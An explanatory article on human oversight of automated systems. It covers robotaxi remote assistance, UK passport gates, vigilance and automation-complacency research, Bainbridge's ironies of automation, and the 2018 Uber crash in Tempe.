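# Human oversight of automated vehicles and border checks: how it is designed and where monitoring fails

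## Three ways people supervise vehicles and passport gates

In human oversight of automation, people try to catch and correct a machine's errors while it runs. Self-driving vehicles and passport gates both depend on this oversight, but the people who provide it are mostly out of sight. A robotaxi travels with nobody in the driver's seat. A passport gate compares the photograph on a passport's chip with the traveller's face, so most travellers pass through without meeting an officer. The errors that human supervisors can catch depend largely on how a case comes to their attention.

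On a trip with Waymo, the leading American robotaxi operator, the hardware and software of an automated driving system perform the whole driving task within the conditions its designers set. When the system meets something ambiguous, it may send a question to a remote worker, which Waymo compared to phoning a friend in *Fleet response* (2024). The rider can also call support staff from the car or the app. Joel Ricks Johnson, who films his Waymo rides, told ABC15, an Arizona television station, that he did so when traffic cones in the lane kept his car from finishing a right turn. If the system cannot safely go on, the car pulls over or stops in the road, and Waymo sends a roadside team if necessary. After a collision, staff call the rider and contact the emergency services. Waymo also has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but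 the company wrote in a February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey that it had never used the tool outside training. Remote assistants do not watch the car drive and wait for a mistake at any of these points, as Waymo insists in *Advice, not control* (2026).

Britain's passport gates opened to UK nationals in 2008, according to UKAuthority's *Borders inspector begins examination of e-passport gates*. Officers supervise them in three roles, each of which has its own chapter in *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (2023) by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI). A roving officer may stop a traveller on the way to the gate. According to the ICIBI's earlier report, *An inspection of juxtaposed controls* (2022), this job includes spotting vulnerable passengers. A monitoring officer watches the gates, and a referrals officer takes over the case if a gate rejects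 someone. A traveller can enter the country without speaking to anyone if the gate accepts them and no officer stops them.

### Continuous watch, supervision on request and exception handling

In a **continuous watch**, a person observes a working machine and must notice when it fails and intervene without being prompted. The monitoring officer does this, as does the driver of a car whose assistance feature steers and brakes on the motorway. The driver sees the same road that the car's sensors cover, and nearly all of the time sees the feature working properly. The time available to respond starts when the machine errs, and its length depends on the hazard. A car at 108 km/h covers 30 metres a second, so any delay in noticing the error leaves less time to brake.

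The built-in weakness of monitoring is that the person watching may not notice a problem. People check a machine less when it is usually right, and they get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch. In its *Response to the ICIBI's report on ePassport gates*, the UK Home Office, which is in charge of the border, accepted a recommendation that officers monitor the gates for no more than one hour at a time, as its own guidance already required.

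Waymo's remote workers operate under **supervision on request**, in which the machine initiates requests to a person for information or approval. Their tasks range from checking whether a car is clean or occupied to suggesting a path around an obstacle. They see what the vehicle transmits, mainly camera views and other sensor data. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, the screen also shows the driving system's next planned action. May Mobility's agents can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour.

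Waymo says requests are answered in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the system usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. A late answer should only cause a delay, as long as the vehicle can stay safe while it waits. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered will carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

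The person who answers a car's request may be busy. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 cars. The Spokesman-Review reported that during a power cut in San Francisco, the cars sent what Waymo called a "concentrated spike" of requests, and some stood still for longer than usual. The person may also be wrong. Every company that answered Senator Markey claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office (2026) pointed to an inquiry by federal crash investigators into a Waymo incident that casts doubt on the claim.

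The referrals officer does **exception handling**, dealing only with the cases the machine has rejected. As with a request, the machine starts the process, but the officer decides the whole case, whereas a remote assistant gives advice and the vehicle drives on. The officer has the traveller and the passport at hand, can ask questions, and can take as long as the queue allows. This is the most comfortable of the three positions, but it has the largest blind spot, because the officer never sees an impostor (a traveller using a document issued to someone else) whose face the gate accepts as a good enough match. Giving the officer more training therefore doesn't help catch these impostors.

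### Silent failures and verification gaps

When a gate accepts an impostor, the error is a **silent failure**, meaning that the machine does not recognise it and so neither requests help nor rejects the case. Supervision on request and exception handling both miss silent failures because they depend on the machine to detect its own errors. Only someone who watches without waiting for a request, or who checks a sample of accepted cases, has a chance of finding them. This is the argument for keeping a monitoring officer beside a gate that already refers doubtful cases to a colleague.

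A **verification gap** is a check that the design assigns to a person but that the person does not make, or makes without the necessary information. A driver who looks at a phone while the car steers leaves the first kind of gap. A remote assistant who answers from a camera view that hides the important object leaves the second kind, although the log will show a completed request.

A silent failure and a verification gap can occur separately. If a border agency runs gates with a referrals desk but no monitoring officer, an accepted impostor is a silent failure without a verification gap, because nobody was assigned to check accepted travellers. The remedy then is to change the design. If there is a monitoring officer who has been on watch for three hours, the problem is whether a person can do the job for that long. A verification gap without a silent failure is common and harmless as long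 as the machine is right, so it can persist for years before anybody finds out.

The roving officer does not fit neatly into either description. A gate that compares a face with a photograph may correctly confirm a trafficked child's identity. In that case nothing has failed, and the officer is checking something that the gate does not check.

### Who is supposed to be driving

The human's job in a car is usually described by the car's level of automation. The engineering body SAE International defines six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and three of them matter for supervision.

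At **Level 2**, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Supervision is needed because, as SAE International notes, a Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to some events. The feature can therefore be expected to fail silently at times, and the driver guards against this by watching continuously. The web guide *Driving Automation Definitions* says that anyone expected to pay attention is still driving.

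At **Level 3**, the system performs the whole driving task. The driver need not watch the road but must respond when the car issues a request to intervene, or when there is obvious mechanical trouble such as a burst tyre. SAE International distinguishes this readiness from monitoring by noting that someone can hear a fire alarm without having monitored it. The standard requires "sufficient" warning time but sets no fixed length. In its example of a failed radar sensor, the car slows and keeps driving for several seconds while the person takes over. Under this arrangement, nobody has a duty to notice when the system misreads the road without detecting its mistake and the car gives no physical sign of trouble.

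**Level 4** systems, such as those in robotaxis, need no driver, active or on standby, as long as they stay within set conditions such as a mapped district or fair weather. When the trip cannot continue, the system itself must bring the car to a **minimal risk condition**, a stable, stopped state. SAE International allows the car to stop within its current path of travel, so a car stopped in a traffic lane can meet the definition and still block an ambulance.

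The levels describe the role that the design assigns to a person, regardless of what the person does. Under the standard, a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, but is neglecting the role. This is sensible for a classification, but it means that a level number is not evidence that anyone is making the checks expected at that level.

### Remote assistance, remote driving and remote monitoring

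A person outside the vehicle may be able to help when nobody inside can. In **remote assistance**, that person sends advice or information to the vehicle, whose own system keeps driving. In **remote driving**, the person controls the steering, braking or acceleration. SAE International illustrates remote assistance with a car that stops for an object in its lane. An assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the system to proceed.

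The line between remote assistance and remote driving is less clear than the definitions suggest. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) divide the vehicle's software into stages that sense, plan and act, and propose a test based on where the human input enters, regardless of what the person's workstation looks like. The person is assisting if the vehicle uses their input only for sensing or planning, and driving if the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators. A worker with a steering wheel could be an assistant if the software uses the wheel's movement only as a hint that the thing ahead is safe to cross.

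Tesla's practice shows why a test is useful. The company told Markey that its robotaxis "are not remotely driven under normal operations", but also described operators who may, as a last resort, take direct control at up to 10 mph. Taking direct control is remote driving, even if it is rare. Waymo's unused 2 mph tool is harder to classify. It lets an agent prompt the car forward at fixed steering angles, and Waymo maintains that it does not use remote drivers. Under Shi and colleagues' test, the classification depends on whether the prompt passes through the car's planning software, which Waymo does not make clear in its letter.

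**Remote monitoring** means observing a vehicle from afar without controlling it, and published definitions disagree more about it than about the other two concepts. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, list it as a separate concept. Shi and colleagues do not, arguing that monitoring only works when the person knows what to detect, so it belongs to whichever task gives it a purpose. Zoox wrote to Markey that its team "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet" and also that its workers are not "in the loop" until a request arrives. Both statements can be true if monitoring means glancing at a fleet display, but a reader could easily take the first to mean that someone is watching the road.

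Definitions also differ on who may start remote assistance. SAE International defines it as event-driven help for a system that has met a situation it cannot manage. Shi and colleagues also count help that the assistant starts after spotting a need, which is only possible while observing the vehicle. Under their definition, a regulator cannot tell from the term "remote assistance" alone whether someone is watching the vehicle continuously.

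Most companies answer worries about bad advice by saying that the vehicle can refuse it. This is a real safeguard when a suggested path has a cyclist in it. It is weaker for the bag in the road, because the advice is in effect telling the system that its own detection is mistaken. Shi and colleagues note that such input may lead the system to ignore an object it has detected, which can compromise its collision avoidance. They conclude that when advice takes a vehicle outside the conditions it can handle, the assistant must monitor it continuously. The assistant's role then changes from answering a request to monitoring the vehicle, with the same weakness as other people who monitor.

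### Counting what people and machines catch

Four terms from the study of detection help to measure these weaknesses. A **hit** is a real problem that the checker flags, and a **miss** is one that the checker passes. A **false alarm** is a harmless case that the checker flags. **Prevalence** is the share of inspected cases that contain a real problem. The numbers below are invented and describe a gate that handles 10,000 travellers.

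| | Gate rejects | Gate accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostors | 8 (hits) | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| Genuine travellers | 100 (false alarms) | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 108 | 9,892 | 10,000 |

Impostors make up 10 in every 10,000 people at the gate, a prevalence of 0.1%. The gate catches 80% of them and wrongly stops about 1% of everyone else, so it is right 99.0% of the time. A single accuracy figure is close to worthless when impostors are this rare, because a gate stuck open would be right 99.9% of the time and catch none of them.

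The two officers behind this gate encounter impostors at very different rates. The referrals officer sees 108 people, of whom 8 are impostors, or roughly one in 14. A monitoring officer who looks at everyone the gate accepts sees 9,892 people, of whom 2 are impostors, or about one in 5,000. If impostors became ten times as common, and the gate and the referrals officer performed just as well as before, the officer would find an impostor in almost half of the referrals.

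Of these figures, an operator is least likely to know the 2 misses, because the gate's records list them as ordinary acceptances. To measure misses, someone has to send known impostors through the gate or re-examine accepted travellers. For robotaxis, the public does not even know how many cases are flagged. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote assistants step in, and none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

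## Experiments on people who monitor reliable machines

Research on how well people keep watch for long periods began during the Second World War, when British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for signs of German submarines. The airmen were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more signals they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Academies.

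### The clock test

In a laboratory task that Mackworth reported in 1948, a pointer stepped around a blank dial about once a second. At irregular intervals the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the person watching had to report it. There were 12 double jumps in each half hour, or about one in every 150 movements, and a session lasted two hours. Detection fell by about 10% after the first 30 minutes and then declined more gradually for the rest of the session.

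This fall in the detection of rare signals as time on watch increases is called the **vigilance decrement**, and psychologists have since found it in many other tasks. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decline is usually complete 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of it comes in the first 15 minutes. If watching passport gates is like watching Mackworth's clock, most of the decline comes well before the end of the one-hour limit that the UK Home Office sets for officers who monitor the gates. The limit may still be a sensible guard against tiredness.

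People detect fewer signals, and detect them more slowly, when the harmless events between signals come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. At a passport gate the harmless events are genuine travellers, so a busy hall should be harder to monitor than a quiet one. Brief signals are also easier to miss than those that stay in view, and people do worse when they cannot predict where a signal will appear.

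A falling hit rate does not prove that people are getting worse at seeing. They may have become less willing to report what they see. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by using false alarms as well as hits. Its measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose an observer starts a watch with 84% hits and 2.3% false alarms, and an hour later has 69% hits and 0.6% false alarms (the numbers are invented). The z values are about 1.0 and −2.0 at the start, and 0.5 and −2.5 later, so d′ is 3.0 both times. The observer can tell signals from harmless events as well as before, but now wants stronger evidence before speaking up.

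Many vigilance experiments show this second pattern, in which hits and false alarms fall together. One explanation is that people learn how rare signals are and become less willing to report them. Sensitivity itself seems to fall mainly in very demanding conditions, such as when signals are faint, events come quickly or the task relies on memory. The difference matters to employers because better eyesight or a clearer screen may not help an officer who has grown reluctant to stop people.

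### Competing explanations for the decline

According to the depleted-resources explanation, sustained attention is hard work, and a long watch uses up mental capacity faster than the person can restore it. Harder tasks should then produce a steeper decline, and rest should reverse it. According to the underload explanation, watching gives people too little to do, so they stop making an effort. A more demanding task should then hold their attention better. A third group of researchers attributes the decline to mind-wandering. They argue that capacity stays much the same, but people lose control over how they use it, and a growing share goes to their own thoughts. People should then report more unrelated thoughts as the watch goes on, and their misses should cluster around those moments.

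The effect of fast events fits depletion, since more events mean more work. But in Mackworth's own experiments, a telephone call during the watch improved detection, which fits depletion less well because answering a call gives little rest. The improvement is easier to explain if the watcher's attention had drifted and the call brought it back.

Experiments that made the task more complex produced conflicting results. When Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and his colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources of signals and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed signals throughout. Loeb and his colleagues found that extra mental demand helped only up to a fairly low level, beyond which the decline returned. Neither depletion nor underload alone can explain all of these results.

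Fisk and Schneider's result is harder to reconcile with the underload explanation. They gave people several hundred practice trials, until detection became fast and almost effortless, and found no decline in performance on the practised task. If too little effort were the only cause of the decline, performance should have declined most on an effortless task. But this kind of practice requires a signal that looks much the same each time, and a complicated machine's failures may vary too much.

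The dispute matters to employers, who have reason to schedule rest breaks if monitoring drains people, or to add other duties if it bores them. Adding duties carries a risk, however, when a machine already does most of the checking.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

Unlike Mackworth's observers, the 40 volunteers in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) had a machine to rely on. They flew a computer simulation for four half-hour sessions, keeping a target centred with a joystick and managing fuel levels by hand, while software monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The software sometimes missed a malfunction, and the volunteer then had to catch it.

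An earlier report on the same set-up, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, covers 24 adults aged 19 to 43. In every ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions moved a gauge's pointer out of its normal range. When the software caught one, a red light came on and the software fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, so only the pointer showed the fault. The volunteer had ten seconds to press the right key before the fault reset.

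For some volunteers, the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught either 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%) or 9 of them (56.25%), which left the person 2 or 7 to find. For the others, reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told all the volunteers that the software was imperfect and that they had to supervise it, but also told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

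The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In each of the other 11 blocks, the people with variable software caught significantly more failures. After the fourth block they were catching over 80%, while detection in the constant group stayed low. The researchers switched the monitoring software off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved but did not reach the variable group's level. In the 1993 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that constant reliability began to do substantial harm after about 20 minutes.

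Their explanation is that people form a view of a machine when they first encounter it and stop revising that view if the machine keeps behaving the same way. The experiment did not measure anyone's view directly. Constant reliability had the same effect at both levels, so people who had to catch 7 failures in a block did no better than those who had to catch 2. That is surprising, but with only about six people on each schedule, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

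Both groups were told to put the joystick and fuel first, so the instructions alone do not explain why the constant group neglected the gauges more. Doing so might have been a sensible use of limited attention if it had helped with the other tasks, but the constant group did no measurably better on them.

In the 1993 paper, volunteers whose only task was monitoring the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability was constant. The poor monitoring therefore came from combining supervision with other work. A driver who only watches the road may be safer than the results from volunteers with several tasks suggest, as long as the driver doesn't also use a phone. A gate monitor who must keep answering travellers' questions is more like the volunteers who also had to use the joystick.

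This is a problem for engineers, because making a machine more dependable also makes it behave more consistently, and people supervised worst when the machine was consistent.

### Complacency and automation bias

Parasuraman's volunteers showed **automation complacency**, which means checking a machine too little because it is usually right. **Automation bias** is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Suppose a car with steering and speed assistance is heading for a stationary lorry. A driver who misses the lorry while reading a message has been complacent. A driver who sees the lorry but doesn't brake because the car has not reacted is showing automation bias. An alarm that makes the driver look at the road would help only the one who was reading.

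Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency when manual tasks competed with the automated one for a person's attention, as in the flight simulation. It affected both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias affected experts, beginners and teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Adding a second person is a common remedy, but it may not help, because a colleague who sees the same recommendation may also defer to it.

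Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, and in a commission error, the person acts on a wrong prompt. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, divide errors slightly differently, associating incorrect advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. They study what happens when a machine first fails after working correctly many times.

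Under both schemes, omissions with different causes look the same to an observer. An investigator cannot tell from a record that nobody braked whether the driver failed to look or looked and trusted the car. Commission errors are also ambiguous, since the person may not have checked the other evidence, may have discounted it, or may have looked at it without taking it in. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both. To separate them, an investigator needs to know where the person was looking, which few workplaces record.

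### Bainbridge's argument

The experiments described so far concern people who fail to notice a fault. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued that noticing the fault would not be enough. She was writing mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

1. Designers regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate what they can.
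2. The operator keeps the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection, and designers may have given little thought to supporting them.
3. What remains usually includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.
4. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. It also requires knowledge of the process, which people acquire by controlling it and seeing the results.
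5. It further requires knowledge of what the process is doing now. A person who has not been controlling it needs time to build this up.
6. A takeover usually happens because something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual at the moment when skill and current knowledge are likely to be lacking.

The fifth step is easy to overlook because it applies even to highly skilled people. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its condition. An operator who must take over suddenly can't prepare this way. A driver who looks up from a film has the same problem and far less time, and even a good driver won't yet know which cars are in the next lane.

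Lost manual skill also makes faults harder to diagnose. An experienced operator changes a process smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and has to wait to see the result. If the readings then look strange, an out-of-practice operator cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

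Bainbridge also objected that companies install an automatic system because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors, faster and more accurately, the operator cannot verify its work as it happens and can at most judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. Alarms help, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Keeping a written log does not guarantee attention either, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

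She also predicted a problem that would take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant had manual skills from running it themselves, but their successors would not. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may therefore require the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by examples, and some of its steps are stronger than others. She cited Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, but his figures do not support so absolute a claim. A 10% fall in detection is serious if each miss could sink a ship, though people keep most of their ability to detect signals. Parasuraman and colleagues later found that people with a single task monitored efficiently, which is also hard to reconcile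 with her view that the job is humanly impossible. However, the software in their study failed far more often than the unlikely faults she had in mind would occur.

The claim that control keeps people informed has better support. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected system failures better when controlling the system by hand than when monitoring an automated one. Strauch, a retired staff member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, argues that accidents since 1983 illustrate Bainbridge's concerns. They do, but accident files are a selective record because they include takeovers that went badly and leave out cases where the operator noticed the fault and corrected it.

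### Out of the loop

Researchers call the difficulty of taking over after a period of automation the **out-of-the-loop performance problem**. It is closely tied to **situation awareness**, a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions using stored knowledge, and then made the system fail.

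People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while the system worked. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a change from active to passive processing. Someone watching a computer choose a route can see the same information as someone choosing it themselves, but doesn't have to consider the alternatives. This would explain why a better display alone may not solve the problem, and it gives experimental support to Bainbridge's point about current knowledge.

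People can stay involved in different ways, depending on whether the machine gathers information, suggests options, chooses one or carries it out. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber varied this division of labour in a simulated control task with 30 people. Participants recovered less well from automation failures when they had not been carrying out the task themselves. This suggests that approving a machine's plan prepares people less well for a failure than carrying out the plan does.

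A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments to see whether such a trade-off holds more generally. They ranked systems by **degree of automation**, which increases as a machine does more of the work and as it moves from handling information towards deciding and acting. Higher degrees of automation improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. When the automation failed, however, people using more automated systems performed worse and had poorer situation awareness. These harms seemed most likely once the machine selected actions as well as analysing information.

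If that is right, a company can measure the benefits of automation every day but discover the drawbacks only when something breaks. A trial without failures would make the highest degree of automation look best. But Jamieson and Skraaning, who compared the findings from complex work settings separately, questioned whether the ranking method behind the pooled result can support conclusions about performance, workload or situation awareness.

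The meta-analysis ordered each study's conditions by degree of automation, ranked the outcomes by statistical significance, and measured how well the two orders matched. Ranks leave out the size of an effect, and they treat two conditions as equal when a study is too small to detect a real difference between them. The meta-analysis is therefore reasonable evidence for the direction of the trade-off, but a train operator or car maker cannot use it to estimate how much worse people will perform after a failure.

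### From the laboratory to the job

These experiments differ most from real supervision in how often the machine fails. Even in the more reliable of Parasuraman's constant-reliability conditions, the person had to catch a failure every five minutes on average. A machine that needed human intervention once in 100 hours would fail 1,200 times less often. Researchers do not run experiments at that rate because it would take weeks to get a single observation per person.

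Laboratory experiments probably overstate how well people monitor reliable machines. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection becomes less accurate as signals become rarer, and that people who start with frequent signals do better afterwards than those who start with rare ones. Volunteers who see several failures in their first half hour therefore get early practice that the buyer of a well-made car does not. In their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance with automation that was 99% to 100% reliable, but they were extrapolating from software that missed at least one malfunction in eight.

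Other differences could make people better at monitoring at work than in experiments. A volunteer with ten minutes' practice looks for a shifted pointer on a screen, and missing it does no serious harm. A driver may feel the car drift and has a strong interest in surviving. But the radar operators also had strong motives, and the 2010 review found complacency among experts. Motivation and experience probably help, but it isn't safe to design a job that relies on either.

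Skill loss is even harder to study in short sessions. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people handed one of three tasks to the computer for ten minutes, then took it back, and showed no lasting loss of performance. This is reassuring about brief automation but has little bearing on Bainbridge's operator, who may not have controlled the plant for months. The experiment also gave an early hint of how much people miss in an automated task. When asked afterwards about small irregularities in that task, people reported noticing half of them if the computer had done the tracking, but only a quarter if it had managed the fuel. These figures rely on memory because the researchers chose not to ask after every session, so that people would not start looking for irregularities.

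Studies of partly automated cars come closer to everyday use, but their results conflict. In their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some earlier studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Only some found a marked increase in glances away from the road. A driver's reported workload would be a poor guide to safety in any case, because drivers may feel comfortable whether they are checking the road well or have stopped checking it.

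## Drivers who must watch: the Tempe crash and supervised cars

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber, the ride-hailing company, had fitted with its own automated driving system. The system was driving at the time, on a route that Uber's test cars had covered about 50,000 times. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to supervise it.

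Uber's procedures required the operator to monitor the road and the system continuously, hover her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take control in an emergency. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's sensor logs and cameras.

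### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph and was some 350 feet (107 metres) from Herzberg when its radar first detected her.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; classified as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser sensor) detects an unknown object; predicted to stay still | Looking down |
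| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object; predicted to stay still or to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified as a bicycle; predicted to stay still, then to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; too late to steer around it; one-second suppression of braking begins | Looking down |
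| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and system plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | System disengages | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The system tracked Herzberg until the crash but never correctly predicted her path. Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, so for more than four seconds none of its predictions put her in front of the car. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators regularly encountered them and trained for them. When Uber later simulated the crash with software that kept earlier positions and accounted for jaywalking,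 the car started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

Uber suppressed the braking because it worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a more sudden onset of braking than Uber allowed, the software delayed braking for one second. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. If the car could still avoid the collision within its braking limits, it then braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. By a rough calculation, steady braking at 7 metres per second squared from the start of the one-second delay would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph,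 if the brakes had taken effect immediately.

Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to ABC15. The dashboard video, which makes the road look darker than it was, seems to support her because Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the impact. When police repeated the approach under the same lighting, the officer driving could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond in time to prevent the crash, depending on whether the driver first saw her from the bend before the crash site or only after leaving it.

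Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of road.

The logs also show that about 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Three seconds' notice of Herzberg might have been enough. But the system failed silently until 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber's design then delayed the alarm for another second.

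### Uber's decisions before the crash

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and record unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and it gave both jobs to the driver. Uber told the NTSB that the change was an operational decision that let it run more test cars. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

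The NTSB agreed that the tablet had simplified the recording, but concluded that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do and took away someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch. In this case, losing the reminder probably mattered more than the extra work. Vasquez was not using the tablet before the crash, so the extra work does not explain why she missed Herzberg, but she would have found it hard to watch a television show with a colleague beside her.

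Uber had also disabled the Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's automated system was driving. The Uber and Volvo radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and Volvo had not designed the brakes to choose between conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo solved both problems after the crash by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and setting rules for which system had priority.

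Volvo simulated what its emergency braking would have done, using 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo of the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

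With the second operator gone and the Volvo's automatic braking disabled, safety depended heavily on one person's attention, and Uber rarely checked it. A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors told the NTSB that they seldom reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber still identified 18 operators who had broken its phone ban. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

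Oversight therefore failed at two levels, because Vasquez did not make the checks Uber had assigned to her and Uber did not use the video that would have shown this. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

### Blame and the moral crumple zone

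The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, and attributed all three to the company's poor safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB's role does not include assigning legal liability.

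Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony that carries at least a year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. Under the plea agreement, the court would reclassify the offence as a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

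*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) helps explain why people in Vasquez's position are blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a **moral crumple zone**, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

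One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers attributed the accident to human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, and they were misled when the tank stayed full. Managers had also put off repairing equipment that had been causing trouble for weeks.

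Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has examined the system closely. The first days after the Tempe crash fit this pattern. Television stations repeatedly showed video of Vasquez looking down, and the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. By contrast, the press blamed the computer rather than the operators when the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Those accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced them to the manufacturer.

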